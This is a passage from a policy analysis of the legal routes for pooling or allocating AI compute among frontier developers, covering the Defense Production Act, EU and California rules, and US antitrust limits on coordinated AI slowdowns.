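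But none of the companies had to strengthen a competitor, as frontier developers in a pool might have to. A university that used Microsoft's cloud to study the virus took no customers from Microsoft, and the company could expect some goodwill in return. Each company also decided how much to give and kept control of its machines.

The chips are also more valuable now. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report from October 2026, notes that large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI labs, while smaller users struggle to get capacity. It describes National Compute, a new company that pools several providers' capacity. The company planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to a government science programme but charges its other users for what they use. Donating to science and selling to businesses seems a more realistic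 model for a commercial pool than expecting rivals to supply one another for free.

Offering extra chips as compensation might not persuade a frontier developer either. The invented computing centre gains on average because it values a unit of compute about equally in every month. A developer that lost 40 units just before a rival released a new model might lose more than it had gained from years of having 20 extra.

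The consortium also didn't test how long members would keep contributing compute. According to Cohen and Patel, it wound down gradually as applications dwindled. Members therefore didn't have to choose, year after year, between growing demand from COVID-19 researchers and their own work. A lasting limit on capabilities research would require that kind of choice.

The consortium is a much better model for a smaller scheme in which developers donate some compute to outside researchers, for instance to test AI systems for dangerous flaws or to respond to a large cyberattack. Developers could agree on the shares and confidentiality terms beforehand, let independent reviewers choose the projects, and keep the right to decide who uses their machines.

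## Which laws let a public coordinator demand data or direct capacity?

The supercomputing consortium took only what owners offered, but a public coordinator would need legal authority to get records or chips from an unwilling company. In the United States, the strongest candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president demand companies' records and decide whose orders they fill first. The Act would probably let a coordinator get most of the data it needed. It is much less certain that the Act could be used to take compute from one AI developer for another's use. As of December 6, 2026, the Act was due to expire in five days.

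### Whose order comes first

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept orders that promote national defence and fill them before any others. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as far as the president thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. Presidents delegate both powers to cabinet departments. The Commerce Department covers industrial goods and services that belong to no other department, which would probably include compute.

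The department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, use two priority ratings. Orders rated DX come before orders rated DO, and both come before unrated orders. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers.

Suppose the Pentagon hires developer A to train a military model and gives the contract a priority rating. Developer A needs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million GPU-hours, and orders them from a cloud company under the same rating. The cloud company must deliver on time, even if that means delaying developer B, an ordinary customer. Developer A pays for the chips, and section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects the cloud company if developer B sues over the delay.

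Rated orders for compute would move it between rivals without a pool, and the Pentagon already places very large numbers of rated orders for other goods. But they work only for defence contracts, so a coordinator couldn't use them to help whichever member had the longest queue of customers. If every developer had a rated contract, the ratings would also lose their value, as they did in 1942.

The allocation power is broader, and Commerce's rules give it three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, which would suit an emergency reserve of compute. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, and can switch a facility from one use to another. An allotment limits how much of a material, service or facility anyone may use for a stated purpose, so in form it could cap the compute used for capabilities research.

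The same rules allow allocation only where priority ratings would fail or would badly disrupt supply. Officials must spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The government has rarely allocated anything since the early Cold War. One exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power to keep masks and medical gloves in the country.

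### Is cloud computing a service or a facility?

Compute is probably both a facility and a service under the Act. The Act defines facilities as all types of buildings and structures, apart from farms, churches and homes, and includes services related to their use. A data centre easily fits this definition. Services include any effort needed to produce or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and the president decides which technologies are critical. Chips are materials, a term that covers products and components.

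The label matters because section 101(b) lets the president control the general distribution of a "material" in the civilian market only after making two findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship.

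The limit doesn't mention services or facilities, so a government that wanted to ration cloud computing could argue that it was allocating a service and needed no findings. The companies would reply that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that renting out a chip is such a service. No court has decided this question for compute.

If the findings did apply, the first would be fairly easy to make, because chips are expensive, their rental prices have risen and the military wants AI. The second would be harder, because the armed forces need only a small part of the country's compute and could get it with rated orders. A president who took over most of the market would have to explain why rated orders weren't enough.

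### Could the government take compute for a rival developer?

The closest precedent comes from California's energy crisis. In January 2001, natural gas suppliers were refusing to sell to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric because they doubted it could pay. The Clinton administration ordered them to keep selling, relying partly on the DPA, and the new Bush administration extended the order for two weeks. So the government has used the Act to make private companies supply another private company. But the utility was a customer of the suppliers, not a competitor, and millions of homes depended on it.

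Courts have also read the priorities power broadly. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because the government had pressed it and its suppliers to put military work first. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that even this informal pressure could excuse the delays.

The Defense Production Act no longer has a title that lets the president requisition property such as chips. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). A company ordered to sell its machines to a competitor would argue that the government was using the allocation power to revive a power Congress had ended. It would also cite the 1952 steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the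 Korean War. The requisition title was still in force then, but the government admitted that it had not met the title's conditions.

More recently, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on power-plant emissions. The word "allocate" clearly permits dividing up a scarce supply for a war, but it is much less clear that it permits reorganising the AI industry.

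A limited and paid order for a military project would probably survive a legal challenge. An order like the one in *AI 2027*, under which five companies sell most of their compute to a sixth, probably would not, partly because it would break Commerce's rule about disproportionate shares. Commerce could rewrite that rule, but it could not change the Act. A cap on capabilities research would have a chance of surviving somewhere between those two. The government would have to show that slowing research promotes national defence, which the Act defines mainly as military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

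A win in court might also come too late. The Supreme Court decided the steel case unusually quickly, 55 days after Truman seized the mills. Even in that time, a developer with 100,000 extra chips could use 132 million GPU-hours, which a court could not return.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, even temporarily. When the army took over a laundry in Omaha in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the customers it had lost. A cloud company in the same position would have a good claim, but its tenants might not. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output, and a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they could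 be in Omnia's position, although a lease on an entire data centre might count as property.

### The threat against Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms is the best recent evidence of how officials might misuse section 101. Anthropic supplied its Claude models on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon might use the DPA to compel it or declare it a risk to the military's supply chain.

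Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two threats contradicted each other because the government was treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger. The government never issued a DPA order. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

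Section 101 would have been an awkward way to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It requires a company to accept orders it can fill, but Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without the restrictions was a new product on new terms, and the Pentagon could have replied that the software was the same and only the contract differed. No court ruled on the question because no order was issued.

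The Pentagon already had the product and wanted different rules for using it, so the dispute wasn't about a shortage. A coordinator with allocation authority would have similar leverage over its members and could threaten to cut a developer's chip supply in an unrelated dispute. The episode is weaker evidence that such threats succeed, since Anthropic held out and the government gave up on the DPA. But Anthropic lost federal business, and a smaller company might have given in before the threat became public.

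### Demanding the records

Section 705 is much better suited to a coordinator. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or otherwise. Officials can require a company to keep certain records and submit reports, inspect its books and premises, and question its staff under oath. They could ask for an inventory of chips and visit the data centre to count them.

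PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel* explains that before using this power, officials must define the purpose of the inquiry and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The information must also help enforce or administer the DPA, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. A yearly census of AI chips fits that description well. A daily feed of every company's job queue would be easier to justify if the government were already issuing orders under section 101.

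A company that wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer that might spend as much running a small cluster for a few hours. But the Act also allows up to a year in prison, and few executives would risk that to withhold data.

Similarly, if a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information it gave them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who leaks it faces the same fine and prison term. This protects a developer's job logs from publication, but the developer may not trust the president's judgement about when to use the exception.

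Another weakness is that a government coordinator would need people who understand AI clusters, many of whom work for the companies it would coordinate. The DPA provides for a reserve of industry executives who can join the government in an emergency. One of them might learn exactly how a competitor used its chips and then return to his old job. The threat of prison would stop him from handing over documents, but he would still remember what was in them.

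Section 4818 of Title 10, the military's part of federal law, gives the president a similar power that doesn't depend on the DPA's renewal. Under this section, titled *Data collection authority of President* in the U.S. Code, the president can demand records, reports, inspections and testimony. According to PolicyRisk, refusal can also bring a year in prison, and the law protects confidential information. But the data must help to run particular defence-industry programmes, so the section would be a narrower basis for a compute census than the DPA.

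### AI companies report to Washington, 2023–2025

President Biden used section 705 for AI in his executive order of October 2023. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

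The reporting threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For clusters, it was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second at one site. In September 2024, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The proposal kept the general 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ thresholds, raised the minimum connection speed between chips for a cluster to count, and covered companies that planned to cross a threshold within six months. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

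The number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so about 50,000 of them reach the threshold. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 100,000. A company with 70,000 H100s at one site would therefore have exceeded the threshold only at 8-bit precision. The threshold applied to each site separately, so a company with 40,000 H100s at each of four sites would have reported no cluster at either precision, although it owned 160,000 chips.

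A coordinator could have used these reports to map the country's biggest clusters, but not to run a pool, because they didn't cover idle hours, leases or what each job was for. The government had designed them to track dangerous models, which led critics to argue that the DPA exists to secure supplies, not to regulate product safety. The Commerce Department answered that the military needed to know whether the AI industry could provide reliable models. Its case was strongest for the reports on clusters, which are plainly industrial capacity, and weakest for the results of safety tests.

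No court settled the argument. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. The reporting had lasted less than 15 months. A pool that depended on an executive order for its data could lose it just as quickly, even if the underlying law stayed the same.

The government still surveys other industries. Newsroom America's coverage of the DPA includes a survey, announced in November 2026, of about 500 manufacturers that use or could use 3D printing for defence. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department want to know what holds the technology back. A compute survey would involve far fewer companies.

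### Asking chipmakers to volunteer

Before the Commerce Department tried to compel AI companies to provide data, it had asked chip companies for data in a largely voluntary request. In 2021, a chip shortage was closing car factories, and nobody could tell where in the supply chain the problem was. Carmakers said they couldn't get chips, and chipmakers suspected some buyers of ordering more than they needed.

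In September 2021 the Commerce Department published a list of questions for companies that made, distributed or bought chips. It asked makers about their capacity, stocks, order backlogs and delivery times, and about the biggest customers for each product. Answers were due by November 8 and were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had other tools, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), if companies didn't cooperate.

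More than 150 organisations replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The questions about customers caused the most trouble. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, replied without disclosing data about particular customers. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also left out customer details, after their government raised concerns with Washington. Companies could file a confidential version of their answers alongside a public one, but some did not consider this enough protection.

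The answers still allowed the department to report in January 2022 that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Demand had risen 17% over the same period, and factories were running at over 90% of capacity. The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip, such as those used in cars and medical devices, and the main bottleneck was the number of silicon wafers that factories could process.

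A request backed by a mild threat was enough to diagnose the shortage, but it wouldn't have been enough to ration chips. To do that, the department would have needed to compare the customers whose names TSMC and the others withheld, and to check whether each needed what it had ordered. A voluntary compute survey would probably leave similar gaps. Developers might well report how many chips they have, since analysts already estimate it, but not what they are using them for.

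### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30.

Section 2004 of the September 2026 stopgap funding law also extends the DPA, moving its expiry date from September 30 to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48. Smith (2026) reports in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* that it took effect when it was signed on September 2.

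Congress had not yet decided what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, perhaps to February or the end of March, but that some Democrats wanted to use the deadline to restrict money for the war with Iran. On December 6, KFBK News Radio's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) reported that Congress still faced the deadline. A funding deal would renew the DPA only if it included a specific provision to do so, like section 2004.

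The annual defence bill is another possible vehicle, as it was in 2025. House members drafted amendments to it in June 2026. One, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would simply have extended the Act to September 2031. After the midterm elections, however, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) judged the bill's future uncertain.

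If the Act lapses, section 101 expires too. It is less clear what happens to section 705. Under its text, the power to obtain information lasts for two years after the Act expires, but the expiry clause doesn't list it among the permanent sections, so a company that received a subpoena in those two years might contest it. The four permanent sections limit wage and price controls, protect companies from lawsuits for obeying DPA orders, provide for review of foreign investment, and, in section 708, allow voluntary agreements. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes the government using these agreements for munitions.

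A compute pool could therefore still have permission to cooperate even if the government lost the power to make anyone share. The law was in this state for several weeks in late 2025.

The government has coped with a lapse before. The Act expired in October 1990 and Congress didn't renew it until the following August, so the United States fought the Gulf War without it. The government relied on other laws, including a section of the military draft law that lets the president order goods for the armed forces. But those laws serve the military's own purchases, so they wouldn't help a coordinator divide compute among civilian companies.

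### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The DPA Modernization Act, a bill before the House, would extend the DPA for five years and rewrite parts of it. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would narrow section 101. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, but the text seems less restrictive. It adds the emergency condition to the subsection on controlling the civilian market, so ordinary rated orders, and probably a demand like the Pentagon's to Anthropic, would need no emergency. The president also declares national emergencies himself, so the condition is a modest restraint even where it applies.

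Two other changes in the bill would matter more to a compute pool. The first would let the government control a material's distribution in the civilian market for only one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress that the extension was essential. A coordinator that relied on this power would have at most about 18 months, which might be enough for an emergency but not for a lasting limit on capabilities research. The second would let the president act only where "necessary" for national defence, instead of "necessary or appropriate", which would make it slightly easier for a company to challenge the president's actions in court.

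The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 both for refusing to provide information and for breaching confidentiality. It would also stop the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. This could affect job logs, since a developer's inference records include what customers typed. A coordinator would have to ask for totals, or for logs with the conversations removed. The bill would also create a committee on emerging technology, including AI and semiconductors, but only to study it.

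### Europe, California and the new federal bills

The European Union has stronger powers to obtain information from AI companies than the United States now uses. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documents, including a record of the compute used in training, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also test the model itself. Providers must notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

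But these powers apply to models on sale in Europe. The Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market, but it can't ask for a company's list of idle chips in order to lend them out, because that has nothing to do with whether a model complies.

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 comes closer to allocation. If member states declare a semiconductor crisis, the Commission can ask chip companies about their production capacity and disruptions. It can also require certain factories, mainly those that accepted special status or public support under the Act, to fill orders for critical sectors first. Companies that withhold information can be fined up to €300,000, and a factory that ignores a priority order can be fined up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. The factories accepted the possibility of such orders in return for benefits, much as centres in the proposed computing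 reserve would get extra machines in return for a promise. But the Act covers chip manufacturing, not computing time on chips that a cloud company already owns.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the removals and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require an inventory of compute. If a developer chose to put a compute split in its framework, as Dean and Larsen suggest, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a false statement about following the framework. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The state would own the cluster and could therefore allocate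 its capacity without taking any from private owners.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three large AI bills that members of Congress had put forward by early that month. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. On-site evaluators could check compute logs far better than officials reading quarterly reports. The article mentions no power in any of the bills to move compute from one company to another.

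| Source of power | Data officials can get | Authority over capacity | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, sections 101 and 705 | Almost any record needed to run the Act or study industry | Priority orders and allocation for national defence | Prison or fine for disclosure, but the president can lift secrecy |
| Title 10, section 4818 | Records for certain defence-industry programmes | None | Similar to the DPA |
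| Commerce request of 2021 | Whatever companies volunteered | None | Confidential and public versions |
| EU AI Act | Model documents, including training compute | None, though it can remove a model from sale | Duty to protect trade secrets and source code |
| EU Chips Act, in a declared crisis | Chip companies' capacity and disruptions | Priority orders at some factories | Use only for the stated purpose |
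| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incidents, risk summaries | None | Redaction, and exemption from public-records requests |
| Federal bills of late 2026 | Evaluations of frontier models | None over chips, though the regulator could block models | Not settled |

Every compulsory power in the table belongs to a government. If the companies ran a pool themselves, they couldn't issue a section 705 subpoena, and an official who passed them a rival's confidential records could go to prison. Their coordinator would have to be a public body, work from totals that officials had cleared for release, or get the records through contracts with members.

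## Does competition law allow AI developers to pool compute?

Contracts that give a private coordinator its records and authority could themselves break competition law, because the coordinator's members are competitors. American antitrust law would probably let AI developers build a research cluster together and, with some care, share idle chips. An agreement to limit one another's research would be much riskier and would probably need a new law or government sponsorship.

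### Two risks under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which also hindered railroad pooling in 1917, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, courts usually apply one of two tests. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without studying their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

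The first risk for a compute pool is an agreement to limit output. If developers agree to train fewer models or release them later, customers get less than they would under competition. Courts normally treat a bare agreement of this kind as illegal per se.

The second risk is the exchange of sensitive data. Suppose developer A learns that developer B has no spare chips until March. A can raise its prices immediately, because its customers can't move to B. If A also knows B's cost per GPU-hour, it knows how far B could cut prices in response. A can also estimate roughly when B's next model will appear if it knows B's training plans. A coordinator needs much of this data to run a pool. Exchanging it is not automatically illegal, but it can help companies collude without discussing prices.

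Recent cases on pricing software suggest that passing the data through a computer program doesn't remove the problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts asked whether a pricing algorithm pooled competitors' non-public information. If it did, the claim could proceed. These rulings don't settle whether a compute scheduler is legal, because a scheduler doesn't necessarily set prices. But a court would probably ask what each member could learn from it.

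### A research cluster, a scheduler and a cap

If three developers built a cluster of 100,000 chips to test models for dangerous capabilities, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because the cluster would add capacity and each developer could still compete with its own machines. Felstead lists shared compute for safety work among the useful forms of collaboration and thinks courts would probably uphold most of them.

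The members' side agreements would need more care. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a restriction can escape per se treatment if it supports a legitimate joint project. A rule for dividing the cluster's time would easily qualify, but a promise not to build other clusters probably wouldn't, because the project could work without it. The members could also break competition law when buying the chips. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* reports that the European Commission fined several ethylene buyers €260 million in 2020 for coordinating their price negotiations. Buying chips for a jointly owned cluster is easier to defend than agreeing on what each member will offer Nvidia for its own chips.

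A shared scheduler for idle chips also has a good case under the rule of reason, because it puts more compute to use. But some members, such as Google and SpaceXAI, also rent out chips, so charging one price for all idle capacity might be price fixing among competing sellers. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a single price for a licence covering thousands of composers' music, partly because no composer could offer such a licence alone and each remained free to sell separately. A similar argument could apply to a compute pool if it offered something no member could offer alone, such as instant access to whichever site was free. It would be safer to let each owner set its own price and let members trade outside the pool.

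An agreed cap on capabilities research is the hardest case. Developers could argue that research is an input rather than a product, and that courts have too little experience with such caps to condemn them without a full inquiry. But they would be agreeing to compete less in the activity that produces better models, and safety might not justify that. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. The argument that racing to build AI is dangerous seems similar.

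Felstead compares four ways to arrange a pause in AI development, and a cap would raise the same issues. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. If the companies sign a contract to pause, they risk a court treating it as illegal per se. Each company could instead promise an independent auditor that it will pause if any company's model fails a test. This might improve their chances of being judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still reduce its competitors' output. If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

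The wording of an agreement also affects its legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow capabilities development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but only if the companies really do set their timetables independently. If companies agreed among themselves to adopt the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, they would be capping the compute left for capabilities research, even if the agreement never mentioned a cap.

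The European rule is similar. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, including limits on technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves enough competition. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been, whereas a cap would aim to make AI safer. But the case shows that companies can break European law by agreeing to limit innovation, even if they don't discuss prices or sales.

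### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

American companies have had little official guidance on these questions. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered research ventures that had at least three comparable independent rivals. A venture between two of the five largest American AI developers might just have qualified for the second zone, but one that included all five probably wouldn't have.

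The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, and took comments until May. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in July that they had issued no replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) had asked for a safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety, and the Mercatus Center had asked for guidance on joint infrastructure for data centres and advanced compute. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wanted to restore the 20% zone and add a 25% zone for joint research.

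The question became urgent on September 12, when Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei suggested that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and possibly on how much compute they used for training. The government wouldn't have to take part, Amodei wrote, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown but said work could begin without an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

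Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because they were partly discussing different activities. Companies can probably share information about a dangerous flaw without a waiver. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to violate antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for coordinating the pace of development. Limiting training compute is much closer to coordinating the pace of development than to sharing vulnerabilities.

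Officials showed little enthusiasm for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and antitrust protection. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said officials were considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance. He offered to meet any frontier developer, but none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

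Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a private body to set standards. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

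But FINRA's authority depends heavily on government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join a body like it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its rules. An AI authority without a similar law couldn't make anyone join. If its members agreed to refuse chips to a developer that failed its tests, they could also face a claim for organising a boycott. The authority would face less legal risk if it set common units or auditing methods for compute. Federal law gives qualifying standards bodies some antitrust protection, but doesn't extend it to the companies that take part.

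Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California on September 18. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite an open letter that AI company employees signed in July. The plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own.

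The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since several companies can reach the same opinion independently. A signed pooling contract would remove that difficulty for future plaintiffs. The damages could be large. If ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and an illegal agreement makes the service worth 5% less to them for a year, they lose $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million.

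In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance can influence a court, but it doesn't stop subscribers or states from suing.

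### An independent custodian for the data

A pool can reduce the second risk by giving its records to an independent custodian. Each developer reports its chips, jobs and costs to the custodian under a separate confidentiality agreement. The custodian matches a job with a suitable machine and tells the two companies only what they need to know. The custodian's staff shouldn't work for a member or move straight to one.

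The agencies' old healthcare rules included a safety zone, dating from 1996, for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers. No provider could account for more than a quarter of any figure, and the results could not allow anyone to identify an individual provider's data. The agencies withdrew these rules in 2023. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the agencies to restore them and broaden protection for data that was aggregated, anonymous or old enough.

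The five largest American developers would have trouble meeting that standard. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 28% of their combined compute and Google DeepMind 26%, so each would exceed the quarter limit in a published total. In a pool of two, each member could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. Data three months old would not help find chips that are idle now. The custodian would therefore have to use current records itself and give members only old or combined ones.

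Some information would still leak. If a developer repeatedly asked to borrow chips and the custodian found none, the developer would learn that its competitors were busy. A custodian also doesn't legalise the decisions that members make with the data, such as an agreement on a cap, even if they never see one another's logs.

### Research ventures under federal law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint ventures some protection. A court must apply the rule of reason to a contract that carries out a qualifying venture. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, their liability is also limited to actual damages for conduct covered by the notice. In the subscription example, that would be $120 million instead of $360 million. The agencies publish a notice naming the members and the venture's general purpose, so a pool that used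 this protection couldn't stay secret.

This law suits a joint research cluster well because it covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research data. Members can also operate shared facilities and license the results. But the law excludes exchanges of cost, price and sales information that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

The law would help a scheduler much less. It generally excludes using existing facilities for production unless they make a new product or technology. It probably wouldn't cover a pool that used members' existing chips to answer ordinary customers' questions, though it might cover one that used them only for research.

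The law also excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, as a cap on capabilities research would. Felstead proposes an amendment to allow pauses in response to specific safety triggers, under a transparent and time-limited process. Without that amendment, companies would have to defend a cap under ordinary antitrust law and risk triple damages.

### FEMA's agreement of 2020

Section 708 of the DPA offers stronger protection. If the president or an official with delegated authority finds a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. Companies that follow it have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. They can also defend against breach-of-contract claims if an action they took under the agreement in an emergency was the main cause of the breach. The contract defence could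 protect a developer that delayed a customer's work to lend out its chips.

FEMA used section 708 for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated the power to the health and homeland security secretaries. FEMA drafted an agreement and held a public meeting on May 21, where companies and others could comment. The Justice Department then had to find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement took effect on August 17, for up to five years.

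Manufacturers and distributors could then sign the agreement, but they could coordinate only under a more detailed plan of action for a particular kind of product. FEMA published the first plan, for masks, gloves and other protective equipment, in December. Four more followed in May 2021, for tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases. A sixth, for transporting supplies, followed in October.

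Under each plan, FEMA ran a committee of the companies that had joined. It called the meetings and set their agendas, and the Justice Department and the FTC could monitor them. Companies gave sensitive data to FEMA, which was supposed to combine it or remove identifying details wherever possible before sharing it. The committee could then discuss where supplies were short and how to direct them. Companies could join or leave as they chose. The defence covered only actions within the agreement and its plans, and a company that relied on it would have to prove it had followed the rules.

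The first plan came more than eight months after the president's order, so the agreement was too late to help with the search for masks in the spring. A business review letter was quicker. On April 4, 2020, the Justice Department told five medical distributors that it didn't intend to challenge their work with FEMA to bring in supplies. But the letter couldn't protect them from private lawsuits.

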